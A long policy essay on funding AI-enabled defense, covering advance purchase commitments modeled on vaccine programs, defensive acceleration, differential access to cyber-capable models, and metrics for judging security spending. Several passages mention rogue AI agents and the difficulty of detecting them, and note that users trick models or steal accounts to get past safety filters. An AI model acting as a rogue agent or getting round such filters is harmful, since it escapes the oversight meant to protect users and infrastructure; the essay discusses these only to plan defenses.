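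Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government placed large contracts for six vaccines based on three technologies. Two never won American authorization, and a third didn't win it until 2022. Spending on the failures was sensible because nobody knew in May 2020 which vaccines would work. The program had about $18 billion by late 2020, or 0.13 percent of the nearly $14 trillion in lost output that the Market Shaping Accelerator cites for the pandemic. But Warp Speed bought vaccines against a disease that had already spread worldwide, and companies knew that people would want them. It also drew on years of earlier research into mRNA, the genetic instructions that two of the six vaccines carry into the body.

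The cancellation of later mRNA projects may matter more for a future threat. In July 2024 BARDA hired Moderna to develop an mRNA vaccine against bird flu, and the agreement eventually covered five other types of pandemic influenza as well. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) canceled the $760 million contract in May 2025, according to BioSpace's *Moderna Scores $54 Million From CEPI To Fund Bird Flu Vaccine*. The same month, Moderna announced that 97.8 percent of participants in an early trial had reached antibody levels associated with protection. In August HHS said it would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million.

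CEPI, an international partnership that funds epidemic vaccines, later gave Moderna $54.3 million, about 7 percent of the canceled sum, for a final-stage trial. In return, Moderna will reserve a fifth of its manufacturing capacity for this vaccine to supply poorer countries.

VaxGen lost its contract after missing a deadline, but Moderna lost its contract because HHS had come to distrust the technology. A government should be able to stop funding a technology it no longer trusts, but every company that saw the cancellation has a reason to ask for more money next time. In the invented example, a one-in-five chance of cancellation adds $75 million to the payment.

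### American countermeasure funding in late 2026

The authorization for the law behind these programs ended in 2023, and many of the law's powers now depend on temporary extensions in spending bills (Reiling's *Twenty years of PAHPA modernization through reauthorization* (2026)). On November 24, 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill to renew the law (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026)).

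Funding continues, though the White House and the House of Representatives disagree about the amount. The 2026 figures come from ASPR (2026), the HHS office that oversees BARDA, and the president's request comes from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. The House figures come from bill text quoted in Fleetwood's *Congress Wants $3.3 Billion for Future Influenza Pandemic, Vaccines, Other Medical Countermeasures*, a blog post hostile to the spending.

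| Program | Fiscal 2026 | President's request for 2027 | House bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $1,050 million | $654 million | $1,060 million |
| Project BioShield | $850 million | $725 million | $880 million |

About $105 million of the proposed BARDA cut only moves salaries to another budget line, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*. The remaining cut is about $291 million, or 28 percent.

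Even the House figures fall far short of what federal planners think the country needs. The College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026) puts their estimate at an additional $66.9 billion through fiscal 2031, or roughly $13 billion a year. Such estimates show assessed need and don't replace the president's budget requests, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). Agencies also have little reason to underestimate their own needs.

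Congress is more willing to pay for defenses once people are sick. GHTC, a coalition that promotes global health research, says BARDA's program for emerging infectious diseases has no dedicated funding and has relied mainly on emergency bills for Ebola, Zika and Covid-19. BARDA has $10 million in 2026, about 1 percent of its budget, for "Disease X", a placeholder for a germ nobody has identified yet.

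### Designing the purchase

VaxGen's failure is a good argument for paying for some research before delivery. In the invented example, a $50 million grant would halve the sum the company has to raise and let the government lower the payment on success from $300 million to $100 million. The government's average cost would stay at $75 million, but it would lose $50 million whenever the drug failed. The government shouldn't cover all the research, because a company that privately puts its chances at 5 percent would turn down both of these offers but might accept a grant for the full $100 million.

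The best number of suppliers to support depends on how close the product is to being ready. Suppose two companies each have an independent 25 percent chance of success, and only one can collect the payment and the sales. Adding the second company raises the chance of at least one success from 25 to 44 percent, which adds $375 million to the expected benefit and $100 million to development costs. But each company now risks losing to the other, so the payment has to rise from $300 million to about $357 million. Kremer and colleagues warn that, for a distant target, reserving money for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first. Several suppliers make more sense for a vaccine already in trials, because they keep prices down and protect against a factory failure.

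A buyer can pay for finished doses, the ability to make them, or both. A stockpile is ready on the first day of an attack, but it expires. In 2007 GAO warned that the government could lose $100 million a year as its anthrax vaccine expired, according to CIDRAP's *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management*. A standby factory takes longer to help but can make a product against a germ that nobody foresaw. The Market Shaping Accelerator proposes a commitment to buy both for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. The commitment would maintain a stockpile of 20 million doses for 20 years and produce another 60 million in an outbreak.

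Someone also has to write the specification. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security works with intelligence agencies to assess deliberate threats, while health experts consider where new germs could emerge. A group of agencies then sets priorities, as ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) explains. Kremer and colleagues expect companies to lobby for specifications that fit their own products and exclude their rivals'. Companies with a nearly finished product lobby harder than those with an early idea, and politicians prefer a success they can announce while still in office. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the money.

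Even when a specification is clear, it can be hard to check whether a product meets it. Nobody can ethically expose volunteers to inhaled anthrax, so the evidence that the vaccine Cyfendus works after exposure comes only from animals, according to its maker, Emergent BioSolutions (2026). A buyer who commits in advance has to decide early whether such evidence will be enough. VaxGen's contract began before the FDA had settled what data an emergency anthrax vaccine would need.

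A promise of payment, however generous, won't persuade companies to invest if they don't believe it. Congress set aside BioShield's original $5.6 billion in advance for ten years. For the next five years it authorized $2.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), but an authorization only permits later spending, so companies had to wait for each year's budget. The pneumococcal pledges were safer because the World Bank backed them with its own balance sheet. A government could also agree to pay a large fee if it cancels. It would still need to be able to withdraw if a product proved unsafe or a company missed its milestones, but the contract should list those reasons.

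### Whether the method suits AI-enabled defense

An advance purchase works best when the buyer can describe the threat, the product stays useful for years, and a test can show that it works. The entries here are judgments.

| Defense | Can the buyer describe the threat in advance? | How fast does the product go out of date? | Can the buyer verify success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine against a known germ | Yes | Over years, unless the germ changes | Usually, in human trials |
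| Software-repair service | The kind of flaw, but not each flaw | Within months | Yes, on hidden test flaws |
| Detection of rogue AI agents | Only partly | Whenever a more capable model appears | Partly, with staged attacks |
| AI-designed drug or vaccine | Yes for a known germ | Like any other medicine | In the same trials as other medicines |

Software repair has the weakest case for an advance commitment, mainly because the threat is already here. On October 22, 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because of the PHP flaws, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In the invented example, a developer needed no guarantee once the threat had a 40 percent chance of appearing. For software flaws, the chance is close to 100 percent. Free software still lacks a paying customer, but steady funding for its maintainers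 addresses that more directly than an advance commitment would.

A repair tool also becomes obsolete much faster than a vaccine. Suppose a government promises $100 million for a tool that can fix 80 percent of a set of hidden flaws by 2029. If an ordinary coding model can do this by 2028, the government must either pay $100 million for something it could get with a subscription or break its promise. It could instead pay only for fixing flaws that the best general model can't fix, but that standard would rise as models improved, so developers would want more money.

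Standby capacity is the medical idea that transfers better. A government could pay engineers a retainer to drop their other work when a serious flaw appears in widely used software. Retaining fifty engineers at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year. The contract would have to specify only how quickly they must start and how to test the repairs, not the flaw or the AI model they would use. Such a team might have shortened the two-month repair of PHP, though engineers new to the program would have had to learn it first.

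A system for detecting rogue agents resembles a countermeasure against a future disease. Companies will pay to protect their own files, but nobody has a strong reason to prepare for agents far more capable than today's. Losses from such agents could also exceed what any private buyer can cover. A contract to buy such a system needs a test of whether it works, and that test is hard to write. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless actions. It raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If the contract required only a 90 percent detection rate, the buyer would have to pay for this detector, though few security teams would want it.

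Testers can stage attacks only with models that already exist, so a buyer could pay for a detector in installments. Instead of paying $300 million the day the detector first passes, it might pay $60 million a year for five years, each time after the detector passes a secret test against the newest models. The company would probably want more than $300 million in total because it would bear the risk of falling behind. Even so, this seems better than stockpiling a detector that could be obsolete within a year.

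AI-designed countermeasures fit the medical model most closely, because the result is still a drug or vaccine. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using OpenAI's life-sciences model to help design countermeasures, and CEPI is using it in vaccine development, including for an Ebola strain that has no licensed vaccine (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). In May 2026, the World Health Organization declared an outbreak of that strain an emergency. IPPS (2026), the secretariat of an international effort to have countermeasures ready within 100 days of a new threat, expects AI to shorten development significantly.

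How much this reduces the need for a guarantee depends on which costs AI lowers. Suppose early laboratory work accounts for $20 million of the $100 million, and AI cuts it to $5 million. The guaranteed payment falls from $300 million to $240 million. If AI also doubled the chance of success to 50 percent, the payment would fall to $70 million. The higher chance of success matters far more than the laboratory savings, but nobody yet knows how much AI improves a drug's chances of passing human trials.

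Faster design also strengthens the case for funding factories rather than stockpiles. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, notes that an attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known germs that infect people, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. Paying $300 million for a countermeasure to each would cost $450 billion if every project succeeded. If AI can design a good candidate within days of an outbreak, it makes more sense to pay in advance for the trial sites and factories that any candidate would need.

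Moulange also criticizes researchers for releasing AI tools for vaccine design without checking whether vaccine developers want them. He proposes randomized trials to measure how much a tool helps expert defenders. A purchase commitment could include a cheaper check by requiring laboratories to pay part of a tool's price, since a laboratory that won't pay even a tenth probably doesn't need the tool. Countries that received the pneumococcal vaccine paid part of its cost, and Kremer and colleagues argue that such copayments keep donors from buying products that meet the specification but don't suit the users.

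### Proposals and first attempts

The Market Shaping Accelerator's proposal for a $3.5 billion commitment to antivirals is the most detailed in biosecurity. The Accelerator estimates benefits of $3.7 trillion, about 1,000 times the cost. An estimate that large deserves suspicion, but the plan would still be worthwhile if the true benefit were a hundred times smaller. Each country would receive doses in proportion to its contribution, which would reduce free riding, though countries that paid nothing would still benefit if the drug slowed the spread of a disease.

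Others want institutions that can make such commitments repeatedly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating Advanced Market Commitments and Prizes for Pandemic Preparedness* proposes a US government group to design these commitments for vaccines, with prizes for intermediate technical goals. The National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025) recommends a dedicated fund for rewarding results, and loans from development banks so that poorer countries can place advance orders during a crisis.

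Proposals for AI-enabled defense are much vaguer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists advance commitments, tax credits and government purchasing among the incentives that could draw companies into work on resilience to AI. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense at the Atlantic Council asks the United States to invest in AI-enabled surveillance and countermeasures. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* comes closest to a specification. It calls for a national effort to reach Level 5, the highest in a defined set of security levels for AI systems. A government could promise to rent computing capacity from the first company to meet that level, provided that independent attackers had tested the company's security.

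Britain has gone furthest in spending money, but it mostly funds the work directly. Its 2026 budget includes £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents and £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports a further £165 million for AI biosecurity. A new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The companies will contribute credits, model access and technical support, which can help design a vaccine but can't pay for its manufacture.

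Britain has also made an advance commitment in AI, although it isn't for defense. Its AI hardware plan sets aside £150 million to buy new kinds of chips from young companies (UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*). The government modeled the commitment on its Covid-19 vaccine orders and will pay only if the chips meet set performance standards, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. Chips suit this kind of commitment because a buyer can measure their speed and power use on delivery.

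Britain chose instead to buy research from startups on tools that manage the risks of AI agents. This is one of four challenges in a £100 million program, and the National Cyber Security Centre is a partner in it. The companies receive money upfront and keep their intellectual property, according to ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*. The finished tools will still need buyers, and a company building tools to manage agents more dangerous than today's may not have any yet.

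## Giving defensive uses of AI priority

Changing what developers work on and who gets the results first can increase protection, as can spending more. Suppose an AI model can find flaws in pump controllers. Waterworks are safer if the controllers' manufacturer gets the model in March and criminals get it in July than if both get it in July, even though the model costs the same to build.

### Defensive acceleration

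In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to the best direction. He points out that solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to pay for research. The ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to protect it. These cases are good evidence that people can steer technology, but they took many years, and an AI-enabled attack may leave much less time.

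Buterin calls his approach d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the *d* also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he describes the aim as building technology that makes defending easier than attacking, without handing more power to a central authority. His examples include air filtering, vaccines with openly published recipes, and mathematical proofs that a program does what it should. He thinks people who want defense but don't care about decentralization overlook the danger that the protector can itself become the threat.

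According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin's first essay inspired the startup incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a program for founders of defensive companies. The program covers their living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. Private funding like this could produce a better intrusion detector, which a company can sell, but it does little for a free encryption library.

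In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) admires Buterin's essay but thinks it leaves out the main difficulty. Safety and security are often public goods that markets undersupply, and Buterin didn't specify how the market would have to change to make them more profitable. A carbon price, for example, makes it more profitable to cut pollution. Nielsen also claims that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. A government could provide that profit without charging patients more, for example by buying vaccines in advance.

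### Ways to divide the money

Buterin's 2025 essay discusses three methods of funding public goods, all of which try to avoid leaving the choice to a central planner. In quadratic funding, many people give to the projects they value, and a sponsor tops up the gifts. If the gifts to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A hundred people who give $1 each secure $10,000 for their project, of which the sponsor pays $9,900, while one person who gives $100 secures only $100. The formula rewards broad support because free riding is worst for goods with many beneficiaries. If each donor gives until another dollar is no longer worth it to them, donor *i*, who gives cᵢ, stops when a further dollar of project funding is worth √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ) to them. These fractions add up to one, so the last dollar of funding is worth exactly a dollar to everyone combined,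 which is the social optimum.

The result assumes that donors know what a project is worth to them, but few hospital patients have heard of the software library that encrypts their records. Buterin concedes that quadratic funding tends to become a popularity contest in which only software that people see gets money. Cheating is also easy, since someone who splits a $100 gift among a hundred false names collects $10,000.

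The formula also does not separate defensive projects from offensive ones. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin recalls a funding round where some of the largest sums went to Twitter influencers whom others considered harmful. He observes that a fully neutral system would fund both sides of a war. For the next round, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, but many participants hated the idea.

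The second method, retroactive funding, pays for work that has already proved useful. A small group of experts chooses the projects, which limits the popularity problem but favors projects whose leaders know the experts. Deep funding, Buterin's newest proposal, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a program. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether 2,000 or 200,000 of them, which suggests that people answer broad questions about value badly. AI models compete to estimate all the contributions, and jurors check a random sample.

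Suppose deep funding assigns $100,000 to a web server. If half the server's success comes from an encryption library, $50,000 goes to the library. If a fifth of the library's success comes from a small component, $10,000 of that goes to the component's maintainer, even though almost nobody has heard of the component. Deep funding looks like the best of the three methods for software such as OpenSSL, provided that the jurors can judge the contributions.

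But all three methods only divide money a sponsor has already provided, so they leave much of Nielsen's question open. Buterin comes closer to answering it when he suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe. That would influence a cloud company more than a small hospital, which couldn't pay the damages.

### Matching access to the defender

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier, more fully or more cheaply than everyone else. A 2025 framework applies the idea to AI models with cyber skills and describes three approaches, along with four schemes that a developer could adapt.

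| Approach | When it fits | Example schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The skills pose little risk, or open models already have them | Early access and financial help for many companies that build security tools for essential services |
| Manage access | The skills could do serious harm in the wrong hands | Vetted researchers may write test attacks, while a filter blocks everyone else. Or a small group of major software and security companies searches its products for flaws before release |
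| Deny by default | The skills would give a criminal the abilities of a hostile government | The model's owner stages attacks on defenders' systems and reports the weaknesses, without handing over the model |

Glasswing and Daybreak, the access programs run by Anthropic and OpenAI, are versions of managed access.

The framework sorts defenders by how much depends on them and how well they can use and guard a powerful model. Keystone defenders, such as Microsoft and the large cloud companies, rate highly on both. Many power and water companies are critical but have old equipment and few AI specialists. Independent security researchers, whom the framework calls force multipliers, are skilled, but less depends on them. The first two groups have priority, though a water company may benefit most if its supplier gets the model.

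To choose an approach, a developer first tests what the model can do, on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced government). The model's overall score is its highest score in any area. The developer then picks a specific goal, finds the defenders who could achieve it, and decides how much access they need.

Suppose a developer wants to secure pump controllers, and its model finds flaws and writes working attacks as well as a human expert, which is level 4. The developer would do better to manage access by approving the controllers' manufacturer and a few researchers than to give every waterworks an account, because few waterworks have programmers and thieves could steal the passwords. If the model could plan and carry out a government-grade attack by itself, the developer might search for flaws on its own computers and send the manufacturer only the findings. If anyone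 could already download an equally capable model, the developer should promote access, since keeping its own model from defenders would barely slow attackers.

The framework doesn't say at which level a developer should move from one approach to the next. That leaves a lot of room for judgment, and a developer in a hurry to sell a model has a reason to judge its dangers leniently.

### What a head start buys

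Early access helps only if defenders use the time to make repairs. Let H be the head start, the months between defenders and attackers getting a capability, and let T be the average number of months it takes to repair a system. If every unrepaired system has the same chance of repair each month, the share of systems repaired before attackers catch up is

1 − e^(−H/T)

| Average repair time | Four-month head start | Seven months | Ten months |
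|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 98% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Three months | 74% | 90% | 96% |
| Six months | 49% | 69% | 81% |

With a four-month head start, an office laptop that updates itself is probably safe, while a waterworks that takes six months to make repairs has about an even chance of being safe. Halving its repair time to three months raises that chance from 49 to 74 percent. Extending the head start to seven months instead raises it only to 69 percent, and reaching 74 percent would require eight months. Only the ratio of head start to repair time matters, so halving the repair time always helps as much as doubling the head start.

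These invented figures are probably too favorable to the defenders. Somebody has to find the flaw and write the patch before anyone can install it, and the PHP fix alone took two months. If that leaves two of the four months for installation, the slow systems reach only 28 percent. Some old controllers will never get a patch.

The average repair time also does not show which systems remain exposed. Suppose half the systems take an average of one month to repair and the other half take eleven, so the overall average is still six. After four months, owners have repaired 98 percent of the fast half but only 30 percent of the slow half, and 97 percent of the systems still exposed are slow ones. Funding technicians for the slow half would therefore do more than any help for the fast half.

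### How long attackers have to wait

A developer can restrict its own model to give defenders a head start, but that head start may end when someone releases a similar open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards.

The best estimate of this delay comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months before it. AISI also tested both on a simulated company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did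 worse.

AISI concludes that open-weight models trail frontier models by four to seven months on cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In June, one of its officials gave a similar estimate of five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates a lag of four to eight months for AI ability in general, based on outside data. In the table, a lag of four to seven months protects 49 to 69 percent of systems that take six months to repair.

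Defenders' head start can be longer or shorter than the lag between closed and open models. AISI measures the lag from a closed model's release, so defenders who get the model two months before release have two more months to prepare. But criminals may not have to wait for an open model if they can trick a closed one into helping them or steal an approved user's account. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it has seen. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that does well on them may still fail against a guarded company.

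Open models are also cheaper to run. At list prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the head start ends, attackers may therefore pay much less for the capability than the first defenders did.

To lengthen the wait, Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years if AI shows signs of causing a catastrophe. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week, and the bodies couldn't exempt individual users. Adding a year to a four-month head start would raise the slow systems' share from 49 to 93 percent. But the cut would also take computing power away from defenders, and models that people had already downloaded to ordinary computers would keep running. Buterin calls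 the measure a stopgap because he expects that within about five years a laptop will do what takes a supercomputer today.

### Reserving computing power and AI labor

Because faster repairs are valuable, some proposals go beyond early access and set aside resources for them. The 2025 framework recommends that developers reserve computing power for chosen defenders, raise their usage limits and charge them less, but it gives no amount. Developers would bear most of the cost through discounts and lost sales, though governments could help with subsidies or tax breaks for operators of essential services.

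Most proposals with a specific figure are for research on making AI itself safe. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on learning to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible for this work in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that much computing power. A promise to reserve computing power for defenders could fail in the same way unless someone outside the company can check how much the defenders receive.

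Suppose a developer could sell $1 billion of computing a month. Reserving 5 percent for defenders for four months would cost it at most $200 million in sales, and less if some of its computers would otherwise sit idle. Keeping a new model from all other customers for those four months would cost $1.2 billion if the model would have brought in an extra $300 million a month. The reservation costs much less, but by itself it doesn't keep the model from attackers.

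A developer can also reserve AI labor for defense by having its own agents search widely used software for vulnerabilities, then write and test patches, before it releases the model. Outsiders then get the finished repair without using the model. If this removed three of the six months that a slow repair takes, the share repaired in a four-month head start would rise to the 74 percent in the table. Installing the patches would still take technicians' time.

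A model's owner could also use reserved AI labor to stage test attacks for defenders, but setting up such a service is expensive. If the owner charges enough to recover the cost, the organizations that need the tests most may not be able to afford them. A government that wants small utilities to benefit would probably have to buy the tests for them.

### Objections to favoring defenders

Most cyber skills are useful for both attack and defense, and Nielsen expects any attempt to label technologies as defensive to be difficult, since many countries call their nuclear weapons defensive. Supporters of differential access can reply that it limits who gets access as well as which skills they get. A manufacturer that learns of a flaw in its controller can fix it, while a thief can only exploit it. This reply weakens as more users are approved, because criminals have more accounts they could steal.

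Some AI skills also favor defenders more than other skills do. The 2025 framework lists five well-known attacks on infrastructure, including those on Colonial Pipeline and Ukraine's power grid, and attributes all five mainly to misconfiguration, such as remote access without a second proof of identity. Five chosen cases can't show how often misconfiguration is the main cause. But an AI tool that checks an owner's settings from inside the network gives attackers little they don't already have, so developers could offer it widely before deciding who should get more dangerous skills.

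Restricted access could also favor incumbents. If a large security company gets the best model months before a startup does, it can build a better product and take the startup's customers. The framework acknowledges this risk to competition but leaves it for further study. An independent body could decide who gets access, especially when an applicant competes with the developer. Restrictions should also expire once an open model has the same capabilities, because after that they mainly protect the companies on the approved list.

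Buterin's version of defensive acceleration is harder to reconcile with restricted access, because he wants defenses that work without anyone deciding who the good people are. In nine polls of his followers, most preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by any single group, though Nielsen notes that these followers already tend to distrust central authorities. A patch is compatible with both approaches, because everyone can use it even if only a few approved people can write it.

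Selection can become political too. Under the framework, ties to hostile countries count against an applicant. That makes sense for a model that could help a foreign military, but a hospital in such a country may run the same software as an American one. Officials might also favor companies that support them. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make favoritism easier to spot, and free patches would protect some of the people left out.

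Finally, a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. The head start lasts only until the least patient developer releases a comparable model, which makes waiting a weakest-link problem. The framework suggests that developers adopt a shared practice, such as giving major software companies 90 days to search their own products with a new tool. Ninety days would be enough to repair about 95 percent of systems with an average repair time of one month, but only 39 percent of those that average six months. An agreement among competitors could violate antitrust law, so a government might have to require or at least permit the delay. Even then, the government couldn't bind developers in other countries.

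A developer can reduce its losses by releasing the ordinary model on time with a filter that blocks only the dangerous cyber skills. Most customers want help with writing, analysis or everyday programming and would hardly notice. But users regularly find prompts that get past such filters, so the developer should pay people to attack the filter before release, and withhold the model if they succeed.

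## Judging whether the spending bought protection

After choosing a remedy, a funder still has to find out whether it worked. Attacks that don't happen leave no record, so the funder can learn little from counting breaches unless the program is huge. Suppose a small waterworks has a 2 percent chance of a serious attack each year, and monitoring halves that chance. A study would need about 2,300 plants with monitoring and another 2,300 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year.

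Better detection can also make effective spending look ineffective, because it can raise the number of reported break-ins. Suppose intruders break into hospitals 100 times a year, and the hospitals notice and report 30 of the break-ins. New AI monitoring then prevents 20 break-ins and detects 48 of the remaining 80. Reported break-ins rise from 30 to 48, even though actual break-ins fall from 100 to 80. Attackers may also move to other targets or try harder, which changes the count again.

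The National Academies group sees a parallel with the early internet, when companies could easily show what a new technology did but struggled to measure its security. Funders of AI-enabled defense have the same difficulty, so they need to choose their measures carefully.

### Measures in order of value

The best measure of a program is the total loss it prevents, including losses to people outside the organizations it funds, but this is also the hardest measure to estimate. A program that costs $1 million a year and stops one $50 million attack per decade is a bargain, but in most years its accounts show only the cost. The estimate will also be too high if it ignores attacks that the program displaces onto others. If a state saves its waterworks $2 million by driving attackers to a neighboring state, where they do $1.5 million of damage, it has saved the country only $500,000.

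The next measure is the number of exposed systems repaired, meaning systems that an attacker could reach and that no longer have the flaw. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the organizations in Verizon's yearly study of breaches repaired 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30 percent more than the year before. But the total number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million, so the share repaired fell from about 17 percent to 12 percent. That share can mislead too, because a better scanner adds flaws to the total without making anyone less safe. An evaluator can avoid both problems by listing the flaws on a fixed set of systems at the start and later counting how many remain.

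Flaws that attackers already use should count for more than the rest. According to CyberScoop, organizations in Verizon's study fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The 2026 AI models can't have caused the drop because the data end in October 2025, according to CPO Magazine.

The third measure is the time from discovering a flaw to installing the patch. Verizon's median for flaws in the CISA catalog rose from 32 days to 43. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) separates the delay in writing a patch from the delay in getting it onto users' machines, and a program that shortens only the first may protect few people. Averages mislead when they leave out unpatched flaws. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it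 had sent them. The two-week average probably reflects the easier cases. Survival analysis, a method from medical research, corrects for this by including the unpatched flaws.

The fourth measure is coverage of the weakest operators. It shows gaps that an average hides, such as ten unpatched plants on a network where ninety others have installed the patch. But a plant may count as covered because it has a monitoring tool, even if nobody there reads the alerts.

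Flaws found and licences issued come last, because they measure a program's output. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by November 2, 2026, and knew of patches for 629. VulnCheck's lower count of 217 fixes probably includes only those visible in the public ledger. Since May, the patched share had risen from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had almost tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. Supporters can cite the first change and critics the second, but neither shows how many users installed the patches.

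Even the number of reports is uncertain. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November total was lower than October's because the company had found many duplicates and stopped counting them. A funder that paid for each finding would have paid for those duplicates.

### Another dollar for discovery or for repair

A defender can spend money on finding flaws before attackers do or on ending attacks faster once they succeed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats this choice as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to its spending on discovery and repair, and the attacker sees both before deciding how hard to search for a flaw. The paper is about protecting AI systems, but attackers and defenders also race to find flaws in other software.

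Let *m* be the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ the rate at which it ends successful attacks, and *a* the attacker's effort. Each unit of effort finds flaws at a rate *r*, which here has nothing to do with the earlier ratio of losses. Then

chance of compromise = ra / (ra + m)

expected time under the attacker's control = (1/μ) × ra / (ra + m)

The attacker gains *v* for each unit of time in control and pays *c* for each unit of effort. It gives up when

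mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c

The defender can therefore deter the attacker by finding flaws faster, ending attacks faster, or both. Cheaper attacks raise θ, which makes deterrence harder.

If the attacker doesn't give up, let s = √(mμ/θ), which measures how close the defender is to deterrence, and let *L* be the defender's loss per unit of time under attack. The value of a little more of each defense, per unit, is

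discovery: b = Ls / (2mμ)

repair: e = (L/μ²) × (1 − s/2)

If a unit of discovery costs κ and a unit of repair costs η, the next dollar should go to discovery when b/κ is larger than e/η, and to repair when it is smaller. If both ratios are below 1, neither is worth buying. In the table, *m*, μ and *r* are 1, *v* is 4 and *L* is 8. The middle row is Majumdar and Chavan's example, and the other rows change only the cost of attacking.

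| Cost of a unit of attack effort | Chance of compromise | Value of more discovery | Value of more repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.0 | 7.0 |

In the middle row, the next dollar is better spent on repair than on discovery unless repair costs more than three times as much per unit. When attacks cost a quarter as much, that threshold rises to seven times. AI that makes attacks cheaper therefore strengthens the case for repair, because more attacks succeed and shortening each one does more good.

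Attack counts can also mislead in the model. In the last row, raising discovery from 1 unit to 4 leads the attacker to increase its effort from 3 units to 4, yet the chance of compromise falls from 75 to 50 percent. In another of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, attackers compromise the defender 58 percent of the time whether it can buy both defenses or only discovery. They stay in control less than half as long when it can buy both, a benefit that a funder counting only breaches would miss.

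"Repair" in this model means ending a compromise, not patching a flaw before anyone exploits it. Majumdar and Chavan assume a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, so their model has no patch backlog. A funder could adapt the model by defining *m* as the rate at which owners install working patches. If a team finds 100 flaws a month but owners can install only 10 patches, *m* is 10 a month, and another scanner would not raise it.

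The model also assumes that each side works at a constant average rate and that harm grows with the time an attacker stays in control. These assumptions fit a hospital locked out of its records better than a theft of patient data, which may be over within an hour. The numbers are illustrative, and *L* covers only the defender's own losses. If other people lose three times as much as the defender, both kinds of defense are worth four times as much to society as to the defender. The better use of the next dollar stays the same, but more spending is worthwhile.

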